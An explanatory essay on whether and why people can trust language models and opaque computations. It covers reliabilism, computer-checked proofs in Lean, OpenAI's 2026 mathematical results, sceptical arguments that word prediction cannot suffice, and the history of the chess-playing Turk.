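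A how-possibly explanation is enough to answer someone who says that a language model *cannot* be doing what it seems to do, because that is a claim about possibility. One such objection is that a program that only predicts the next word could never do arithmetic. But if the text so far is "25 × 12 =", the best prediction is "300", and a program that works out the product will make that prediction more often than one that does not. Training rewards good predictions, so it could produce weights that carry out multiplication.

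A model that answers 300 may have stored the answer from its training text. It may also have added 250 and 50, multiplied 3 by 100, or used a method that no schoolteacher would recognise. All of these give 300, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. Finding out requires looking inside the model.

The hidden-worker theory is also a how-possibly explanation, which is probably a large part of its appeal. Everybody knows that people can write letters and sort coins, so once the visitor at the fair thinks of a man in the box, she stops being puzzled and can easily mistake her relief for a discovery. She has only found one way the coins *could* get sorted. If the owner showed her a drawing of a workable coin sorter, he would have found another, and neither of them would yet have shown what was in the box.

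### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Many philosophers of computing now argue that a person can have good reason to believe what the machine produces even if nobody ever provides the how-actually explanation. They came to the problem through scientific simulations, which predict the weather or the spread of an epidemic using more calculations than anyone could check.

Someone who finds a process opaque in Humphreys's sense might still learn what she is missing, so Humphreys adds a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all its relevant elements. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) interprets the relevant elements as the steps of an argument for the result. A person may then fail to know all the steps because she has no access to them, as when a computer discards them faster than anyone could read them.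 She may also have access to every step but not enough time to check them all.

A program that prints "hello world" is not opaque, because someone who understands a computer's circuits could write it in machine code and justify every step. A climate simulation is made of the same sort of steps, but it has too many for anyone to justify in a lifetime. By the same standard, a single token from a large language model is essentially opaque to everyone, because working it out by hand would take thousands of years.

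If people were justified in believing only what they could check step by step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They argue that researchers may believe the results of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable, and they name four sources of evidence that it is.

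Durán and Formanek consider testing the strongest of these sources. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its designers intended, and validation compares the results with real-world measurements. Researchers can also build several different simulations of the same thing and see whether they agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues did this for epidemics in Italy, comparing a simulation of individual people and their contacts with one of travel between larger areas. The other two sources are the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

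Julian Newman, a critic of Humphreys, objects that opacity is a sign of bad engineering. He argues that people can understand software and correct its errors if programmers build it from well-designed modules. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself relies on hiding details, since a programmer who uses a module is not supposed to worry about what happens inside it. Newman's objection is weak for trained networks anyway, because no engineer divided the weights into modules.

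A more serious difficulty is how anyone knows that the process is reliable. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Most people feel that he isn't justified in believing this, but simple reliabilism implies that he is. Durán and Formanek deal with this kind of case by requiring that scientists who rely on a method of testing also be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit that they can't say where those reasons end.

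Applying the theory to chatbots raises another problem, because "the process" that has to be reliable could be the chatbot in general, the chatbot doing sums, or the chatbot multiplying two twelve-digit numbers. Its record may be excellent under one description and terrible under another. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It matters in practice because people use chatbots for many different tasks, and a good record with recipes is a poor reason to trust the tax advice. Chatbots are also harder to verify than simulations, because you can check a simulation's program against a set of equations, while nobody wrote down what a language model's weights are supposed to compute.

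Even so, reliability seems to me the right test of whether to believe an answer, though it doesn't show where the answer came from. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If it reliably makes good coffee, the next cup will probably be good too. This would be equally true if a person hidden inside were making the coffee.

### Proofs too long to read

Even mathematicians may need such arguments, although a proof is supposed to let readers see for themselves that a theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that readers could not check in this way. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that no two regions with a common border share a colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them, which took more than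 a thousand hours.

The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditionally a proof was surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could check all of it, but nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. He concluded that those who accept the theorem are relying on the result of a kind of experiment, and so they know at least one mathematical truth partly by experience.

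Tymoczko made the point with a story about mathematicians on Mars. Simon, a genius who has proved many important theorems, begins to announce results whose proofs he says are too long for anyone else to follow. The other Martians have learned to trust him, so they write "Simon says" at the difficult places in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. If it is more respectable, that is because people have better evidence, from physics and engineering, that computers are reliable.

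The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused being a proof with being easy to check. Surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and new ways of finding out don't change the idea of proof. It is also unclear how much mathematicians ever relied on surveying proofs themselves. The classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra, fills thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and most people who use it have trusted others to check nearly all of it.

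The four-colour proof became easier to trust in 2005, but no easier to read. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research announced a version of the whole proof, including the computer's part, that a program called Coq could check. Mathematicians can now trust a general-purpose checker that people have used on many other proofs, instead of software written for this one problem.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a more recent checker of the same kind, and mathematicians now also use it on proofs written by AI. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines "even", for example as twice some whole number, and then states the theorem. The proof writes the two numbers as $2k$ and $2m$, so their sum is $2(k+m)$, which is twice a whole number. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms,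 or theorems it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

The kernel checks only the lines of the proof, so it would accept the same lines from a professor, a language model or a hidden team of graduate students. A mathematician can therefore be confident that an AI's theorem is true without understanding anything about the AI. For the same reason, a successful check is no evidence that an AI wrote the proof.

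The check also leaves a good deal to people. If someone mistakenly defines "even" as "four times some whole number", Lean will still accept the theorem, since two multiples of four also add up to a multiple of four. The proof would be valid but about the wrong numbers, so someone who knows what "even" means has to read the definition and notice the mistake. Someone also has to make sure that the author hasn't added a convenient axiom or used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for steps to be proved later. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, so these problems are easier to catch than a bad definition.

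This became urgent on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from a model it had not released. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs". The collection contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By the next day, OpenAI had found a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. It revised another fourteen manuscripts and withdrew these three, leaving the 719 that Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) describes.

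Lean catches slips like a wrong sign, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) was still giving that figure at the end of November. An early count in *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), from the French news site Actu Alt Plus, found Lean proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The two figures may count different things, because one result can have several manuscripts. Either way, checking most of the collection still depends on people reading it. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

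Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. This request is reasonable by Durán and Formanek's standard, because a record of reliability has to include the failures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science. If each of the 372 families of results answers one of them, the model produced a result that OpenAI thought worth publishing for about one problem in eleven. That rate is weak evidence of how often a published proof is wrong, but readers can't judge how reliably the model signals that it can't solve a problem without seeing its responses to the rest.

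A Lean proof of a theorem may differ from the proof in the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the simple theorem that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave a chatbot, GPT-6 Astra, a "proof" that factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When they asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean, it found the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The Lean proof correctly establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify the written argument.

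Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a proof that OpenAI had announced in September. The proof is meant to show that a smooth flow governed by the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. One written estimate controls a function by using four extra derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on). The closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result, and reaches it by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but leaves the manuscript's own argument unchecked. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

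This matters to mathematicians because they usually want to learn from a proof why the theorem is true and to use the idea elsewhere. According to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one senior mathematician tried to read the manuscript on a favourite problem of his and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof of the same theorem would assure him that it was true but might be no easier to learn from.

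A later announcement by OpenAI is an extreme case of this separation of belief from understanding. On 26 October the company claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematically sound object. This is part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Five outside physicists examined the claim and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

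Lean could not check their judgement that the formal statement matched the problem, and Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, attacked that judgement in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He pointed out that the official description of the prize problem excludes proofs that obtain the theory only as a limit of approximations, by an argument called compactness, unless other methods establish that the limit has the right properties. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official description, nevertheless told Mint that the result was a "very important milestone". The committee has since released the written proof too, but reading it won't settle what the prize problem requires.

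## Arguments that predicting words could never be enough

Some researchers argue that a program trained only to predict words can never use language as well as people do. They know how language models work, so they aren't simply baffled by them. But experts may call something impossible because they have a proof, because the models have failed at it so far, or because they can't see how prediction could achieve it. Only a proof shows that something is impossible, and only for the task and kind of machine it describes.

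### Five meanings of "cannot"

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts these arguments using the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems computers can solve and how quickly. It distinguishes five claims about human-level language. The last column lists what a defender of each claim would have to show.

| Claim | What it means | What would establish it |
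|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer program could produce it | A proof like Turing's about programs that stop |
| Intractable | A program could, but it would take impossibly long | That every method is too slow for the cases people handle |
| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but a language model couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data | That human language in particular has this property |
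| Not representable | No setting of the model's weights would produce it | That making the model larger would not help |
| Category error | Producing language is not a computation at all | An account of what else it is |

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer program can match human mathematical insight. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Penrose holds that mathematicians can see that such statements are true. Critics reply that nobody has shown that mathematicians are consistent. Rapaport (2026) concludes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is still no generally accepted argument that any essential part of thinking is uncomputable, except possibly conscious experience.

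Guerzhoy reads many of the other arguments as claims that language is unlearnable. One reason is a theorem from around 1990, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like over a bounded range of inputs. This makes it hard to argue that no suitable weights exist, but training might still never find them.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

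In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A accepts the reply because she assumes whoever sent it meant something. Finally a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to tell her, and the bear eats her.

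The story illustrates a definition. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

that pairs each expression *e* with the communicative intents *i* it can evoke. An intent is what a speaker is trying to achieve, such as getting someone to open a window, and to understand *e* is to recover *i*. A model trained only on text is given the expressions but never the intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn *M*.

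No chatbot's output could refute this conclusion. Researchers had recently trained programs to translate between two languages using separate texts in each, without any paired examples. Bender and Koller suggest that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Their claim about meaning is therefore compatible with a perfect translation or a perfect sonnet. Guerzhoy classifies theirs as a category-error argument. A critic can still reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, or argue that text contains enough traces of people's intentions for a model to recover them.

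Bender and Koller also made testable predictions about performance. They tested GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, in the octopus's role. They gave it a short passage in which a man chased by a bear asks a survivalist what to do with his sticks, and printed the first five continuations. One piece of advice was to "Take one stick and punch the bear" and then run to the store. Another was to place the sticks over his head, which would stop his heart and his fear. When they replaced the survivalist with the film character Crocodile Dundee, the advice was "Just hug it and die."

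They then asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number: seven, six, ten and five. The other turned into a story about somebody called Blake. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

The second half of that prediction failed almost at once. In May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference that July, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so it was a fair test. Given a few worked sums as examples, GPT-3 got essentially all two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones, but only about 9% of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found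 17, so GPT-3 can't have copied most of its answers.

Today's chatbots are a less direct test because companies train them further on graded answers, and often on pictures and on code that has to pass tests. Bender and Koller explicitly allow that such training could teach a model something about meaning. The mathematics that OpenAI published in 2026 therefore doesn't refute their claim about pure language models, but it shows how far a system that writes one token at a time can get. If you ask a current chatbot about the bear, it will typically tell you not to run, to back away slowly, and to use the sticks to look bigger.

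They went wrong partly because the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from, while a language model's training text includes survival manuals. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant. That may be true of meaning as they define it, but the amount of text clearly matters for giving advice about bears.

They also argue that, since people always have new things to say, an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This overlooks the possibility that the octopus could work out its replies. A pocket calculator can answer far more sums than anyone could list, without storing the answers. Their argument doesn't show that training on text couldn't produce such a method, so at this point it depends on not seeing how training could do so.

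### Parrots

Bender returned to the subject with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of the paper is about other problems, such as the energy that training uses and the prejudices in the training text, but its title gave critics of language models their best-known phrase. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and "stochastic parrot" describes a program that strings together bits of language it has seen, according to how often they go together, without any reference to meaning.

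Guerzhoy takes the phrase as a comparison with an older kind of program, the n-gram model. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows the previous *n* − 1 words in its training text, and predicts in proportion to the counts. With *n* = 5, it uses only the last four words. If it processes numbers digit by digit, for example, no amount of training will let it add two twenty-digit numbers, because the first number is too far back to use by the time it starts to write the answer.

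That is a sound argument about n-gram models, but modern language models don't have this limit. Attention lets them use information from any earlier token in the text they are processing, and their weights can combine it in ways that no table of counts records. The comparison may still describe how a poorly trained model behaves. GPT-2's sums look very much as if it had picked a number at random from those that tend to follow "equals". The phrase also includes the claim about meaning, which doesn't depend on n-grams and can't be refuted by a model's sums.

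### What nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue more broadly in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. As Rapaport (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they reason that the only way to build such a machine is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But the brain is a complex system, whose many interacting parts keep changing with their surroundings, and they argue that complex systems can't be modelled that well.

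Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects that saying we "can't" model complex systems may mean either that nobody currently knows how or that nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, and compare it to Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, but they offer no such proof. They mostly describe the failures of existing methods, which Rapaport compares to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. They also cite eminent physicists who thought a sufficiently big advance in mathematics was out of the question.

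Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs such a model. Engineers built steam engines and aeroplanes without being able to predict every swirl of steam or air, and people get by with a partial understanding of the world. Landgrebe and Smith object that an imperfect model of conversation will sometimes miss a pun or respond badly to a cry for help, but Rapaport points out that people also make these mistakes.

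Training weakens the argument further, because people can build a chatbot without first devising a mathematical model of conversation. The trained weights are still such a model, but training produces them. The argument's proponents would still have to show that no feasible amount of training could find good enough weights.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that predicting words could never be enough. Training lowers a model's average error on the examples it learns from. A low average reliably indicates how the model will do on new cases only if they come from the same source as the examples, in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition because it is non-ergodic, meaning that what happens to one person over time can differ from the average across many people.

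One such argument uses an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins half the time multiplies his money by $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with £100, after a hundred rounds the expected average is about £13,000 while the typical gambler has about 50p, so the crowd's average is a very poor guide to one gambler's prospects.

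The gamble is non-ergodic, but two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it is much simpler than real complex systems, but it still shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make something impossible to model. Their point about training is also weaker than they need. If the future may differ from the past, a model's good record doesn't guarantee success, but that doesn't mean the model will fail, since English changes every year and most of it stays the same.

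They did make one prediction that soon looked doubtful. In a passage Rapaport quotes from the book, they called it impossible "to even begin to collect the gigantic amounts of data" that a network would need to give replies that suit any conversation as a whole. By 2023, Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably gave such replies, though he also thought it didn't understand them.

Landgrebe and Smith respond that the benchmarks behind such successes are unreliable. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the models had seen those solutions in training. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which would have made the models look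 worse than they were.

They also grant that language models are "very effective and efficient" at programming when people carefully review the results. This is consistent with their claim about general intelligence, but harder to reconcile with the idea that engineers must be able to model an activity before they can build a machine that does it well.

### A proof about the wrong data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have an actual proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

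$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The left side is the probability that the program behaves suitably in a situation *s* drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}_n$. The fraction on the right is the success rate of guessing, which is 1% if 10 of 1,000 possible replies are suitable. The program has to beat guessing by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which can be quite small. Because this standard is so low, a proof that Dr Ingenia can't meet it in any reasonable time would be very striking.

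The proof shows that if she could, she could also solve a problem that computer scientists already believe to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives a stream of examples, each a string of digits labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to say which. A method that could learn from *any* examples would solve this problem, because you could run it on the stream and check whether the program it produced predicted labels better than a coin toss.

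In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. Dr Ingenia needs a method that learns from examples of human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that learns from practically any examples. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on arbitrary strings of digits. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no efficient method can learn everything, given standard assumptions, and computer scientists had known something similar since the 1980s.

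Guerzhoy shows that the proof would apply equally to photographs with labels such as "dog", because nothing in it depends on the examples being about people. If the proof worked, no program could feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, but a neural network learned to do so quite well in 2012. A program could not even feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

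Defenders of the proof can point out that it doesn't allow completely arbitrary examples, since a reasonably fast program must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little. It still allows the output of cryptographic functions, which programmers design so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is like that.

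Another defence is that people can follow any procedure, including hard ones. But they can't follow long procedures in their heads, and if they write the steps down, those steps can be added to the training examples and make the learning easier. Guerzhoy allows that someone might find an interesting part of human behaviour that can't be learned, and he doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is possible. Proving it impossible in this way would first require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

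In 2026 Guerzhoy added an argument from evolution. If no efficient physical process could produce creatures that use language, then either their appearance on Earth was an astonishing fluke or the assumptions behind the claim of intractability are wrong. This counts against the claim that language users are hard to produce by any means. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't produce people by training them on transcripts of other people.

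### A limit that mathematicians have proved

The best-known proofs about language models are by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who study transformers, the kind of network inside nearly all chatbots. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer handles all the tokens of a text at once. This makes it fast, but a model with eighty layers performs the same number of sequential steps whether it reads ten words or ten thousand.

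In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this restricts what a transformer can work out before it writes anything. They assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the text gets longer, and that the model's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are roughly those a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, using a number of components that doesn't grow too fast with the input.

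A person who hears a long series of swaps among five different cups can easily give their final order by keeping track of the cups after each swap. But if TC⁰ is smaller than a neighbouring class called NC¹, as most specialists believe but nobody has proved, no transformer of this kind can give the right answer for every possible number of swaps without writing out intermediate steps.

The limit applies only to games that are long relative to the number of layers. A machine can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of following the swaps in order. Ten thousand swaps take only fourteen rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. So the proof doesn't rule out a transformer that could handle every game of a length people would play, although training might not find the weights for it.

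Writing down intermediate steps changes the result. Suppose the cups start as ABCDE, the first swap is between positions 1 and 3, and the second is between positions 3 and 5. The model writes CBADE, then CBEDA, and continues in the same way. At each step it needs only the last line it wrote and the next swap. The model reads what it has already written as it continues, so a longer answer gives it more stages of computation with the same number of layers.

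In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cups game at any length, under slightly different assumptions about its design. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in what theorists count as a reasonable time.

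A proof of impossibility should specify a machine, a task and its assumptions, as this one does. The result also undermines the claim that predicting words could never be enough, because the model overcomes the limit by predicting more words. But like the theorem about approximating functions, it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### Success as mimicry

When a model succeeds, a sceptic can still reply that it is only mimicking the people who wrote its training text. The best evidence for this comes from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, three points below the average for untrained people. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they added a version of each problem with one part negated, so that these words no longer helped,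 BERT's score fell to the level of guessing. Bender and Koller cite this result as one of their reasons for caution.

Niven and Kao's objection was good because it could be tested. If BERT relied on the word "not", it would fail once that word stopped being informative, and it did. Similar tests can also show that a suspicion about a model is wrong. A program that has only stored answers should fail when someone changes the numbers in a problem, and researchers can also look inside the model for the method it uses. Each test a model passes rules out a few tricks, though a subtler one may remain.

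Some versions of the objection don't include this prediction. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese, and his answers seem to come from a native speaker. Searle concluded that following rules isn't enough for understanding. Whether or not he was right, the story assumes that rules can produce answers this good, so it can't be a reason to expect a machine's answers to be bad.

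In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro criticises people who define real intelligence so that no machine could qualify, whatever it did. His main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman whose poems Boston printers refused in 1772 because they didn't believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had, but Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are in no way comparable. The example is also imperfect as a case of mimicry, since Jefferson was objecting to the poems' quality when he called them "below the dignity of criticism". The printers' mistake is closer to the argument from incomprehensibility, because they couldn't believe she was able to write the poems and concluded that somebody else had.

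In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the right one. He used it to argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ possible sequences of a hundred words. Even if only one in $10^{200}$ of them made sense, that would leave $10^{200}$, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

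A real chatbot must therefore work out at least some of its replies. It may do this badly, or with a shortcut like BERT's. The best way to find out is to ask it questions for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

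## Suspicions of a hidden player, from the chess Turk to GPT-3.5

People suspected machines of having hidden helpers long before chatbots. Some spectators correctly suspected that a man was operating the Turk, a chess automaton from 1769. A French doctor mistakenly thought a ventriloquist was producing the voice of Edison's phonograph. In 1997 Garry Kasparov suspected that a grandmaster had helped the computer that beat him, and in 2024 some programmers suspected OpenAI of secretly passing chess positions to a separate program. The evidence is against both later suspicions, although no outsider has fully inspected either machine.

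All of these people were puzzled in much the same way, so puzzlement can't explain why some of them were right. It mattered more whether they had noticed anything that a hidden helper would explain better than a working machine would.

### The Turk

Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, told the Empress Maria Theresa during a show of magnetic experiments that he could do better, and then made the automaton. It was a figure in Turkish dress that sat at a chest about three and a half feet long and moved the chessmen with its left hand. The Turk beat Benjamin Franklin and Frederick the Great, according to *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* (Evans, 1939). Kempelen's son later sold it to the showman Johann Maelzel, who brought it to the United States in 1826.

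Maelzel began each show by appearing to prove that nobody was in the chest. He opened a cupboard full of wheels and held a candle behind it, pulled out a drawer, opened a larger and almost empty compartment, and rolled the chest around to show the back. Then he locked the doors, turned a key as if winding a clock, and invited someone to play.

Edgar Allan Poe watched the Turk several times in Richmond, Virginia, and in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) he set out to prove that there was a man inside. He first argued that only a mind could play chess, because no particular move has to follow any other. He accepted that Charles Babbage's machine could calculate, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before.

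But a machine can play chess without predicting how the game will go. It needs a rule that produces a move from whatever position is on the board, and the opponent's move is new data, like the next number someone types into a calculator. Willis had missed this before Poe, declaring in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen* in 1821 that mechanism "cannot usurp and exercise the faculties of mind".

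Poe's most famous argument, from the same essay in the Southern Literary Messenger, is that a true machine would always win. He wrote that once an inventor had found the principle that let a machine win one game, extending that principle would let it win every game. Because the Turk sometimes lost, Poe concluded that it wasn't a machine.

This argument is bad because extending a principle can cost far more than applying it once. Suppose the principle is to examine every possible move, every reply to it, and so on. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking two moves ahead (one by each player) means examining 900 positions. Looking ten moves ahead means examining

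$$30^{10} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{14}$$

Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, it would have needed 34 days to check every possible sequence of the next ten moves, five by each side, assuming 30 choices at each move. Chess programs save time by skipping most positions, but the number left to examine still multiplies with every extra move, so a real machine can play well and lose. No one knows whether perfect play by both sides leads to a win or a draw. If it leads to a draw, no machine could be sure of winning every game.

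According to Evans, the Turk sometimes lost because its operator had drunk too much wine.

### What gave the Turk away

Willis made a much better argument from his observations of the key. Clockwork runs only as long as its spring or weight lasts, so the more work it does, the more winding it needs. The Turk once made 63 moves on a single winding. At other times Maelzel wound it again after seven moves, or three, or none, and the key seemed to turn the same number of times each time. Willis concluded that the key wasn't connected to anything that drove the arm. This was strong evidence because any clockwork figure would have needed a working key, so it didn't depend on any opinion about whether a machine could play chess.

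He also noticed that Maelzel always opened the doors in the same order and showed the machinery only when it was still. If the display were meant to show how the wheels worked, the order wouldn't matter, and an inventor would probably want people to see them turning. A person hidden inside, who had to slide from one compartment to another as the doors opened, would explain both habits.

Poe collected clues of the same kind. The Turk rolled its eyes and shook its head only when the next move was easy, although a figure meant to look thoughtful should do so when the move is hard. Poe suggested that a man inside would be too busy to work the eyes during a hard position. He also noted that the Turk took longer over some moves than others, but he gave this too much weight, since a machine that calculates can also need more time for some positions.

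His best evidence was about Schlumberger, who travelled with Maelzel and had no obvious job except to help pack and unpack. People saw Schlumberger before and after the exhibitions but never during one. When he fell ill in Richmond, the Turk stopped performing until he recovered. The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, which summarised the essay that June, singled out these absences as supporting evidence.

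The arithmetic from the coin sorter applies here. If an assistant with no job during the show had an even chance of missing each one, he would miss ten in a row about one time in a thousand, while a hidden player would miss all ten. Ten absences would therefore multiply the odds that the assistant was the player by about a thousand, unless some other job kept him behind the curtain every night, and Poe could find no such job.

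More direct evidence had already emerged when Poe wrote in 1836. ChessBase's *Edgar Allan Poe vs The Turk* says that two children spying on a show in Baltimore in May 1827 discovered Schlumberger. *Maelzel, Schlumberger and the Turk* says that schoolboys saw him climb out of the cabinet after the show. In 1834, Mouret, a French chess player who had worked inside the Turk, revealed the secret to a Paris magazine.

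The fullest explanation appeared in 1857, after a fire destroyed the automaton. Evans credits it to the automaton's last owner, the Philadelphia doctor John Kearsley Mitchell, though *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player*, which tells the story from the family's side, appeared under the name of his son Silas. The operator sat on a low seat that slid along greased rails, so he could move out of sight as the doors opened. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets, and a small iron disk hung beneath each square of the board. When someone lifted a piece, the disk below it dropped and swung. The operator copied the move onto his own pegboard, chose a reply by candlelight, and worked the Turk's arm through a set of linked rods. George Allen, a professor who knew Maelzel, disputed exactly when the operator changed places but did not dispute his presence.

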